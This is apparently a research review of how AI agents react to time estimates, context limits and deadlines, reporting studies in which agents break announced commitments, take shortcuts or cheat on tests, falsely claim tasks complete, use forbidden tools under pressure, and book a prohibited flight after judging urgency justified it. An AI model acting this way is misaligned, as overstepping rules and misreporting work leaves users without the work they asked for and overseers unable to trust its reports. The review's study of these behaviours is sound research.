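Research on other kinds of statements gives some indication of whether models stick to what they have said. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six standard games from economics. Every player announces a move in public and then chooses one in private. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, a player who volunteers gets nothing. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does and loses $5 if nobody does. If a model and another player have both announced that they will volunteer, the model can gain $1 by backing out.

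On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their promises 72.9 percent of the time when doing so would benefit the model without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when it would benefit the model at the group's expense. In most of their written reasoning, the models showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise.

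However, the models had not made these promises themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and they told each model to maximize its payout. Three of the games offer two moves and three offer six. If each possible announcement appears equally often, a player that ignores its announcement will contradict it half the time in the two-move games and five times out of six in the six-move games, or 66.7 percent of the time on average. GPT-5-mini contradicted its announcements 66.7 percent of the time at every group size. The overall average was ten points lower, which suggests that the announcements had a modest effect on most models.

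Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but a model choosing its own announcement could pick one it had reason to keep. These games also depend on a stated reward for breaking the promise, which an agent's time estimate lacks.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) is closer to agent work, and the models in it made the promises themselves. It tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a job, such as how to read files. Under the default wording, none of the six models ever complied. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it in all ten runs. Removing the tools that let models delegate the work raised compliance from 0 to 75 percent. Agreeing to the procedure evidently did little to make models follow it when an easier method was available.

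Plans are the most common statements that agents make about their own future work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared stated plans with logs of tool use in real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions that had both, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of the planned steps. Much of the abandonment was probably ordinary adjustment, because developers were no more likely to modify the code afterward when the agent had departed further from its plan. Agents might revise their time estimates as freely as they revise their plans.

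Models hold on to earlier answers more firmly when they can see them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model and let them answer again. The model could see its first answer in some trials, while in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer without receiving opposing advice. In people, a similar attachment can develop into escalation of commitment, in which they put more resources into a failing course of action because they have already chosen it.

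These results are compatible if a model's own statements affect what it writes next more than they affect how much work it does. Repeating an answer takes less work than following a tedious procedure with many steps. A time estimate might then affect the final report before it affects the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found something similar. The further the work had departed from the plan, the more the final report resembled the plan instead of the work. An agent that estimated 60 minutes and took 90 might do the job properly and still write that it took about an hour.

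### Stated confidence and causation

Confidence scores are another kind of number that models state about themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined whether models use these scores when deciding to answer a question or abstain. It found that raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 made no significant difference to either the stated confidence or the decision. The models kept answering even when their own scores implied that they should abstain.

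In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The confidence scores predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

Both findings can be true, because the same internal state could produce a high score and a decision to answer without the score affecting the decision. Time estimates raise the same difficulty. If an agent predicts 20 minutes and does a hasty job in 20 minutes, the estimate may have caused the haste, or the agent may have judged from the start that the task deserved little effort. Researchers can separate these explanations only by changing the number after the agent has stated it.

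### Promises that no agent could keep

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that a chatbot has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from one that will not run again until the user writes. They sent models 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar services under five configurations. One had no tools, one had only basic tools, and the other three combined basic tools with a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

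Tang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models with no tools and no information about when they would run. The models failed in 45.9 percent of replies. In 37.2 percent they made a promise they had no way to keep, and in 8.7 percent they claimed to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower failure rate, 4.4 percent, mostly because it told users what it couldn't do. It also judged all the replies in the study, including its own. Human labels showed that it flagged too many replies. After correcting for this, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at 31.5 percent or more.

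They also tried three remedies. A paragraph of facts about when the model runs cut the failure rate by 20.9 points when the model had no tools and made no difference when it had a scheduler. Explicit rules about what to promise cut the rate by 40.6 points without tools, but made models with a scheduler refuse more reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones cut the rate by 42.5 points and caused fewer needless refusals.

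When an agent estimates that a task will take 60 minutes, it can usually do the work, and the only doubt is how long it will take. But if it promises to warn the user at minute 50, and the harness shows the user nothing until the final message, it can't keep that promise while it continues working. It would need a way to send messages during the run, since more effort or honesty wouldn't help.

### The missing experiment

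A direct test needs four conditions, all with the same agent, tasks and tools.

| Condition | What the working agent sees |
|---|---|
| No estimate | The task |
| Private estimate | The task, while a separate session of the same model has made an estimate |
| Own estimate, stated to the user | The task, a request for an estimate, and the agent's reply containing the number |
| Number assigned by the user | The task and the same number in the user's message |

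The private estimate records what the agent would have predicted without letting the prediction affect the work. The working agent sees the same text as it would if no estimate had been made, so the results should be the same in both cases. If they differ, something has leaked between sessions, such as files that the estimating session left behind. Kumaran and colleagues similarly compared visible answers with hidden ones.

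The user's wording also has to match the agent's. If the agent writes "I expect this to take about 60 minutes", the user should write the same sentence. If the user wrote "finish within 60 minutes" instead, the experiment would compare an order with a forecast. When the estimate is the agent's own, the user's go-ahead shouldn't repeat the number.

To test the effect of wrong estimates, the experimenters would set the estimate to 0.5, 1 and 2 times the time the task needs, which they could define as the agent's median time over repeated runs without an estimate. For a 40-minute task, the estimates would be 20, 40 and 80 minutes. Agents won't produce wrong estimates on demand, so the experimenters would have to edit the number in the agent's reply before the work begins. In one task, Kumaran and colleagues similarly replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. A capable agent may notice that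 an edited estimate looks odd, so some runs should keep the original as a check. Adding an estimate of a tenth of the time needed would test whether agents ignore estimates that are far too low to meet, as token elasticity suggests.

Every condition also needs the same clock or token counter. Otherwise the agent may not detect that it has exceeded its estimate, and a null result would show only that it did not track its time or token use.

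The experiment should measure four outcomes:

- the quality of the work, using tests that the agent can't see
- shortcuts, such as deleted tests or missing requirements
- overruns, relative to both the stated number and the real need
- the honesty of the final report, compared with the record of the run

The honesty measure needs human checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether logs supported agents' claims. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims in a sample, while a human coder accepted 36 percent. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's judgments.

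The experiment would need about 680 independent runs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the shortcut rate from 10 to 15 percent. It would have eight groups: three levels of the agent's own number, three of the user's, and the two conditions without a visible number. At the list prices Ofengenden and Andriushchenko paid for a similar number of runs per group, the total of about 5,400 runs would cost roughly $25,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $98,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

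The researchers should also settle their analysis in advance, because someone who can choose among many versions of an experiment could find one that supports almost any conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with a test of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to bias later estimates. Combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of one experiment.

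### What each result would mean

The most informative runs would be those in which the stated estimate is half of what the task actually needs, because the agent then runs late with a lot of work left.

| Result at half the real need | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Neither number changes anything | Agents ignore the number, as they did in Ramp's study |
| Agents run over, say so, and do equally good work | They treat the number as a forecast |
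| Shortcuts increase only with the agent's own number | Agents hold themselves to what they have said, so estimates should stay out of the working context |
| Shortcuts increase only with the user's number | An agent's estimate is harmless until the user repeats it |
| Shortcuts increase equally with both | The number matters, whoever issued it |
| The work is unchanged, but reports falsely claim that the agent met the number | The estimate distorts the account and not the work |

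If the stated estimate is twice what the task needs, and agents run longer without doing better on the hidden tests, that would indicate padding. A null result would apply only to models with ordinary training, since developers can also train a model to match budgets it sets for itself.

If both numbers had the same effect, anchoring could explain it as well as deadline pressure. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which numbers in a prompt shifted models' judgments even when they were irrelevant to the question. An agent that reads "20 minutes" might therefore judge the job to be smaller. An experiment could test this by adding a condition with an irrelevant 20 in the prompt, such as a support ticket number. The timing of the shortcuts would also help distinguish the two explanations, because an anchored agent should plan less work from the start, while an agent under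 deadline pressure should work normally until the 20 minutes are nearly up.

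## What agents do when they believe they are running out of room

An agent can come under pressure from a limit that nobody chose for the job, such as the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a current Claude model holds either 200,000 or a million tokens, and the user's request, the tool definitions, the tool results and the model's latest reasoning all count toward that limit. If the agent on the library migration believes the window is nearly full, it has much the same reason to cut the job short as an agent that is late by its own estimate.

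A model may rush or give up because it mistakenly believes it is running out of tokens. This is informally called context anxiety, a term that refers only to the behavior and doesn't imply feelings.

A model can misjudge its remaining room by miscounting what it has used or overestimating what the rest of the job will take. It can also know how much room is left but misunderstand what happens when it runs out. Many harnesses use compaction, replacing the conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. In 2025, Anthropic advised developers with such harnesses to tell the model about compaction, because Claude might otherwise try to wrap up as it neared the limit. Anthropic's sample prompt included an instruction not to stop early over concerns about tokens.

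### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company moved its coding agent, Devin, to a new Anthropic model in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarized its progress and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed it was near the end of the window, even when it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, while giving very precise figures.

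Cognition first put instructions at the start of the conversation. These weren't enough, so it added reminders at the end of the prompt as well. It then switched on a test version of a 1-million-token context window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally.

This remedy is better evidence about the cause than the shortcuts are, because it changed the limit the model believed it had without changing the room it could use. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, as it stood in October 2025, the programming interface gave Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window at the start of a conversation and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call. After 180,000 tokens of work, the interface would report 20,000 tokens left with the standard window and 820,000 with the larger one, although Cognition's cap would end the work at the same point in both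 cases.

If Cognition's account is right, Devin's shortcuts came from the limit it believed it had, rather than from a general tendency of agents to do worse as a job goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps cut an agent's odds of success by about a third, and padding the context with more text didn't significantly change that rate. Such a decline would affect Devin equally under either window, because the steps and the text would be the same.

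Cognition doesn't say how many sessions it looked at, how often the model took shortcuts before and after the window setting changed, or whether it changed anything else. It's also unclear why the model would misjudge its remaining tokens if the interface reported the figure after every tool call. Perhaps it went wrong between updates, when it had to guess how many tokens its next actions would use. Cognition noticed that the model ran fewer tools in parallel as it neared the limit, which would be consistent with it trying to predict the size of their output.

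Anthropic saw the same behavior in its own long coding runs. Compaction wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 going, so its engineers used context resets, which clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handoff from the previous one. The resets worked, but they made each run slower and more expensive. Anthropic gave no rates either, so there are reports from two developers but no measurement of how common the behavior was.

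In an informal experiment on Sonnet 4.5, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, the model was told that it had about 500 tokens left and should be efficient, when its real allowance was 8,000. Across 50 runs on five small tasks, every answer still passed the experiment's automatic checks. On the one task that asked for a written plan, the plan was 35 percent shorter relative to the code. The plans did not change when the limit was tight but the model didn't know, so the shorter plans were linked to the belief rather than to a real shortage. However, the prompt also asked for efficiency, and each task took only a single reply, whereas an agent hours into a job has far more to leave out.

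*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* recounts that the pattern labeled "desperate" becomes active when the model recognizes that it is using up its token budget. When the researchers amplified that pattern, the model took more shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks. This is evidence that the pattern can cause shortcuts, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary countdown activates the pattern strongly enough to do so.

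### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the only systematic study of context anxiety, but it doesn't involve agents. Six models solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 12 disks take 4,095. The models had to write out every move. The prompt didn't mention length, and nobody gave the models a budget, so any limit they mentioned was their own assumption.

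The researchers gave each model 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks and obtained 1,585 usable runs. They used a language model to read the reasoning in each run and flag statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write. They classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the tested model gave up while claiming it lacked the resources.

| Model | Failures attributed to anxiety | Solved with 10 disks | Output limit (tokens) | Tokens needed for 12 disks |
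|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 8% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 5% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 7% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 22% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 16% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 3% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

The last column shows the 4,095 moves multiplied by the paper's figures of about 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

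Igbinedion and colleagues also asked each model how many tokens its answer had used. The models overestimated by about 24 percent in flagged runs and underestimated by 19 percent in the others. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in flagged runs, after adjusting for differences between models and puzzle sizes. Correct answers were 54 percent longer in flagged runs than in the others.

Sonnet 4.5 is near the bottom of this ranking, although it is the model in which Cognition and Anthropic noticed context anxiety. The two settings probably capture different behavior. In Devin, the model saw a number run down over a long job and hurried to finish. In the puzzle, a model declined to write one long answer. The puzzle behavior is closer to that of an agent that is asked to update 80 files, updates five and describes the rest.

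### Whether the belief caused the failures

The paper argues that models overestimate the tokens they need, conclude that the answer won't fit, and give up. Its data are consistent with that explanation, but also with several others.

After the model finished a solution, the researchers showed it the solution and asked it to count the tokens, excluding the reasoning. This measures how well a model counts the text in front of it, and a model that gives up early has less text to count. If it wrote 100 tokens and then guessed 124, the overestimate can't be the reason it stopped. To test whether overestimating makes a model stop early, the researchers would need an estimate from before it started.

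The error is also too small to explain why a model would abandon a 10-disk puzzle. The answer needs about 13,000 tokens, or 26,000 for a Claude model. Adding 24 percent raises those figures to roughly 16,000 and 32,000, which are still about half the output limit or less. An error of that size could make the difference only if the answer were already near the limit. A model that abandons the puzzle must be greatly overestimating the answer's length, greatly underestimating the limit, or avoiding writing a thousand lines for some other reason.

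At 12 disks, some of the complaints were true. By the paper's figures, the full answer is too long for either Claude model, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 would have fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning if their limits covered both reasoning and the answer. The study therefore counts it as anxiety when a Claude model correctly says that the full answer won't fit. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of the 12-disk puzzles. That shouldn't be possible, because one success in 30 attempts would be about 3.3 percent and the answer is longer than the 64,000-token limit.

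Three people labeled 50 of the reasoning traces to check the automatic detector, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Compared with their consensus, the detector flagged 21 percent of the traces it should have passed and missed 20 percent of those it should have flagged. If those error rates apply to every model, false alarms alone could explain the shares of traces flagged for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini. They can't explain the shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, which would rise to about 89 and 77 percent after correction, so some models did often give up in this way.

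Difficulty could produce both the remarks about length and the failures. The researchers partly addressed this by adjusting for the number of disks, since puzzles of the same size differ in little more than the names of the pegs. But their adjustment assumes that an extra disk lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, and the drops were unequal. From 7 disks to 8, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 60 to 29 percent and o4-mini's from 83 to 61 percent. If a model starts to remark on length at the size where its own accuracy drops sharply, the remarks will appear to explain some of the drop in the analysis.

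Some runs are also long by chance, because the reasoning happens to list moves one by one, and that length can prompt the model to comment on it. That would explain why the flagged correct answers were 54 percent longer, even if worry had no effect on efficiency. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, the flagged correct answers were shorter instead, though accuracy was again lower in flagged runs.

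### Training on reasoning without the remarks

Igbinedion and colleagues came closer to a causal test by retraining GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained it on the reasoning alone from correct solutions, using only solutions whose reasoning contained no remarks about length. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same amount of reasoning from correct solutions, without excluding those that contained such remarks. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers.

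| Test | Flagged, before → after | Solved, original | Solved, filtered training | Solved, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 5% → 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 28% → 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 63% → 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5×5 grid | – | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |

The training roughly halved the share of flagged runs, so the behavior can be changed. Accuracy improved much less. With 7 disks, the share of flagged runs fell by 29 points and accuracy rose by about 3. The percentages match sets of 30 puzzles, which would mean the model solved two more puzzles with 5 disks and one more with 7. Most of the runs that had stopped mentioning length still failed, so the remarks had seldom been the only obstacle to a correct answer. It's also possible that the training removed the remarks but not the model's belief that it was running out of room.

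The control is better evidence for the paper's view. The two copies differed by 11 puzzles out of 30 at 5 disks, which is unlikely to be luck. Training on reasoning that expresses concern about length seems to hurt performance even when the answers are right. But removing the flagged examples probably also removed many of the longest puzzles and changed which models the examples came from, and either change could explain part of the gap. On the 5×5 grid, the control achieved most of the same gain, so the filter added little there.

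Cognition's remedy suggests a cleaner experiment. The researchers could give a model the 10-disk puzzle and tell it, truthfully, that the answer takes about 13,000 tokens and that it may write up to 60,000. If the model solves the puzzle far more often than when it is told only the limit, or nothing, then a false belief was causing some of its failures.

### Stopping with room to spare

An agent can stop too soon even when it knows how much time it has left. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, one agent started a training run that would take about 10 hours, then ended it to look for a faster method. The agent's reasoning mentioned limited time, even though it knew it had roughly 21 hours left. Its instructions had also told it to be patient and to end a training run only if the run couldn't finish in the time remaining. Correcting the agent's belief about the remaining time wouldn't have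 helped, because the belief was already correct. The researchers chose this case to illustrate impatience, so it doesn't show how common such decisions are.

Other agents stop because they misjudge the size of the job. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent with a budget of 5 million tokens concluded that its workload had 49 items, when the workload actually had millions. It handed in 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Of the 60 main runs in that study, 39 ended because the agent declared the task complete.

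In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, too, agents that stop early usually say the work is finished. On its AutoLab tasks, 86.7 percent of the agents that stopped by choice claimed completion in their final message, and only 3.4 percent mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in 10.1 percent of runs. An agent might stop because it believes it is running short and not say so, but these figures give little reason to think that such beliefs cause most early stops.

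Real limits don't reliably make agents wrap up their work. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents had 90 minutes for each task. Of the 660 runs that failed, 79 percent ran out of time while the agent was still working, and 19 percent ended because the agent stopped on its own. A user who sees only an unfinished migration can't tell whether the agent believed it was running out of room, was impatient, or misread the task. The record of the run can help, since an agent that was reacting to a shortage will often have said so in its reasoning.

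### Newer models

Anthropic reports that the behavior faded quickly in its own models. In one account, it says Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, and its engineers dropped the context resets when they switched from Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the behavior "gone". Neither account includes figures, and the small difference between "largely removed" and "gone" matters to anyone deciding whether to keep a safeguard.

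The improvement could come from a change in the model or from a change in the information it receives. According to Anthropic, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic countdown of remaining tokens, and Sonnet 4.5 is now retired on Anthropic's own platforms. If Opus 4.5 had no countdown when the engineers tested it, it had less to react to. The default context window has also grown to a million tokens on most newer Claude models, so an agent that roughly estimates how much it has used will come near the limit less often.

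Cognition is also more satisfied with newer models. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story, Cognition says that agents before Claude Fable 5 could stay on task for minutes or perhaps an hour, and that earlier models would claim the first plausible cause of a fault and then stop. Losing track of a task and settling on an answer too soon are different problems from believing that tokens are running out, and a customer story is unlikely to report any faults that remain.

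Agents have certainly continued to stop early, for whatever reason, since Sonnet 4.5. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested agents on office-style tasks of increasing length. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6 percent of the shortest tasks and 8.1 percent of the longest, and 746 of its 855 failures ended with the agent submitting a final answer. In one of the longest tasks, an OpenAI model completed 11 of 81 required pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The harness had not yet compacted any context, so lost context can't have been the reason.

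A model's tendency to stop early can depend heavily on its harness, the software around it. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 18 percent of 50 finance tasks in the researchers' standard harness and 84 percent in OpenAI's Codex, and the number of failures that ended in a submitted answer fell from 38 to 8. The Codex setup used different tools, a different connection to the model and a different way of managing context, so the comparison can't identify which of these helped.

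Developers can still give newer Claude models a countdown through Anthropic's task budgets, which are meant to make the model pace itself and finish gracefully, for instance by summarizing its findings before the tokens run out. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 do much the same when it didn't need to. The countdown can also mislead the model, because each new user request starts a fresh budget but the count still includes earlier exchanges that remain in the context. If a user replies "continue" after a long first job, the counter may show far less room than the new budget was meant to provide.

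## How imposed deadlines and budgets affect agents' conduct

Users also pressure agents by telling them that a job is due in an hour or that the budget is nearly gone. In the largest experiment on such pressure, agents broke an explicit rule in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 percent with it. But most experiments of this kind combine the deadline with something else, such as orders from executives or a task that honest work can't complete. When the pressure was little more than an urgent deadline, the effects were smaller and varied by task.

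Working differently under a limit isn't misconduct. For example, *Timely Machine* (2026) uses a prompt instructing models that play text games to switch to efficient heuristics if needed and to finish before the deadline, so an agent that does this is following instructions. The experiments below are about agents that break a rule, drop a requirement or cheat on a test.

### A safe tool that never works

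*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 workplace scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (such as an agent copying itself). In each, the agent has two simulated tools that are supposed to complete the job. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause.

The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the back-end system caused it, not its own call. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. After 12 turns, or as soon as it gives up, it receives a message that raises the pressure and gets up to 12 more turns. This happens up to 12 times, so a run can last up to 156 turns.

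Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power, or hints that nobody is watching. As time pressure increases, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the threatened loss grows from under 5 percent of operations to over 95 percent, and progress checks go from monthly to every second. Under resource pressure, the agent ends up with less than 1 percent of its processing power and a single tool call. In every kind of run, the messages start as automated notifications and then come from increasingly senior people, up to executives and board members.

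| Model | Used forbidden tool, no pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless tool name | Average pressure level at violation (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% | 2.7 |
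| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 1.1 |

The last column refers to the runs with the original tool names. All six kinds of pressure raised the violation rate, so the effect is not specific to deadlines. Scores for the six kinds covered similar ranges, though the medians differed, and different model families were sensitive to different kinds.

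The higher violation rate under pressure may not be entirely an effect of pressure either. GPT-4o's rate was 4.7 percent without pressure and 46.1 percent with it, but the no-pressure figure covers only the first 12 turns, while the other counts a violation at any point in up to 13 rounds, with the safe tool failing throughout. A model with a 4.7 percent chance of using the forbidden tool in every round, with or without pressure, would use it in about 47 percent of 13-round runs.

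The same calculation gives 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the model reached 77.8 percent, so extra chances alone don't explain its result. None of the other eleven models exceeded its calculated rate. The calculation is crude, because some scenarios are more likely than others to produce misconduct and a model that has resisted once will probably resist again. Measuring the effect of pressure would require a control group that received 12 neutral messages, such as "please continue".

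The timing of the violations doesn't establish whether pressure caused them. GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B made more than 90 percent of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message, but a neutral message might also have prompted them to try something new. The models that broke the rule did so at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12, which is still fairly mild.

In more than 99 percent of cases, the models said they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool when asked. Yet they used it more often when its name sounded harmless, even though the warning about its consequences was the same. Ordinary shortcuts also have harmless names, such as "skip test", so the results for harmless names may be more relevant to corner-cutting. However, all of these models are at least a generation old, and the forbidden tools did far more harm than a skipped test would.

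### Finding out that the rules and the goal conflict

An agent that misses its own estimate learns that it is late from the work itself, as tests keep failing and the minutes pass, rather than from executives' messages. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies something similar, which it calls agentic pressure. This pressure arises as an agent works and runs out of options, until it judges that it can't reach its goal within the rules. The paper distinguishes this from pressure that comes from a threatening or urgent prompt.

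The first experiment added no urgent language. Agents planned trips under constraints such as a budget and room rules. In one version the job took more than 50 steps, and in another the tools sometimes failed or returned partial results. Agents met a smaller share of the constraints in both versions, and the drop was larger for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones. But long jobs and faulty tools also make the task harder, so agents that exceeded the budget may have lost track of it rather than chosen to exceed it.

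The main experiment adapted three existing agent benchmarks and added a medical scenario. Under high pressure, the user's goal conflicted with a rule, and in some tasks no permitted plan could reach the goal. Safety adherence is the share of applicable rules that the agent followed. Goal success is the share of runs that reached the goal, including runs where the agent broke rules. If no permitted plan existed, a justified refusal counted as success.

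| Model | Safety adherence, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to get results, but only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B reached the goal more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence to the rules fell the most, and it also succeeded less often. GPT-4o's gain could include refusals that were counted as successes.

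In one run, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00, and a rule prohibited air travel. It searched the rail routes, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tried alternatives and confirmed that no permitted route would meet the deadline. It then reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and decided to book a flight.

The library migration could go the same way. At minute 50, the agent has tried several fixes and a third of the tests still fail. Nobody has threatened it, but like the Tokyo agent, it knows from its own tool results that it can't finish the full job within its 60-minute estimate. Agentic pressure is therefore a closer match for a missed estimate than a threat in the prompt is.

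This scenario only partly matches the migration. When Jiang and Tang removed the urgent wording and kept the same dead end, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed. In that case, discovering the conflict wasn't enough to make the agent break the rule. The urgency came from the user, and an agent that misses its own estimate may face none. The migration can also still be finished properly at minute 75, whereas the Tokyo traveler had no permitted way to arrive on time.

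The researchers also tried shielding the part of the agent that makes plans from urgent messages and tool failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of adherence under pressure fell from 0.224 to 0.125, but GPT-4o's fell only from 0.166 to 0.146. Asking agents to critique their own plans hardly changed the loss for either model tested.

### Urgent wording with plenty of time

The experiment by subaud, mentioned earlier for one agent's false report, tested a more ordinary kind of deadline. Claude Code agents built three small programs: a URL shortener, a parser for Markdown tables, and a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a client can make. Some agents were told there was no rush, and others that the work was urgent, had to ship that day and was for a customer demo the next morning. A separate agent then reviewed the code without knowing which instructions had produced it. The experiment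 was run twice.

| Task | Run | Time, calm | Time, urgent | Score, calm | Score, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL shortener | 1 | 110 s | 85 s | 9 | 5.5 |
| URL shortener | 2 | 63 s | 300 s | 8 | 5.5 |
| Table parser | 1 | 103 s | 103 s | 8.25 | 7 |
| Table parser | 2 | 384 s | 720 s | 8.75 | 6.5 |
| Rate limiter | 1 | 164 s | 88 s | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Rate limiter | 2 | 240 s | 420 s | 9 | 8.2 |

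Scores are out of 10, and the parser scores average the reviewer's four ratings. The urgent version scored lower every time. In the first run, the urgent agents were faster on two tasks and equally fast on the third. In the second, they took longer on all three, so the defects didn't save any time.

The agents did not need to save time, because the longest job took 12 minutes and the deadline was the end of the day. Even by their own estimates of 25 to 45 minutes per task, which were roughly 2 to 29 times the actual duration, they had hours to spare. Whatever lowered the scores was therefore a response to the wording rather than to a shortage of time. The defects also varied between runs. One URL shortener written under the urgent wording raised an error for unknown codes instead of returning an empty result, while the next failed to convert addresses to a standard form.

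For the URL shortener, subaud also tried adding four quality rules to the urgent request. The rules were never to drop features, tests or error handling to meet a deadline, and to let the user decide if something wouldn't fit. Scores rose from 5.5 to 7.75 in the first run and 8.75 in the second, compared with 9 and 8 for the calm version. The result is promising but comes from only two programs.

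The larger follow-up, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, weakens the main finding. It used the same three tasks and six wordings. Claude Sonnet wrote 144 programs and Claude Opus wrote 24. The reviewer saw all six versions of a program side by side, unlabeled and in random order.

| Task and model | Calm | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Table parser, Sonnet | 7.60 | 6.67 |
| Table parser, Opus | 8.25 | 7.31 |
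| URL shortener, Sonnet | 7.39 | 7.42 |
| Rate limiter, Sonnet | 7.75 | 8.22 |

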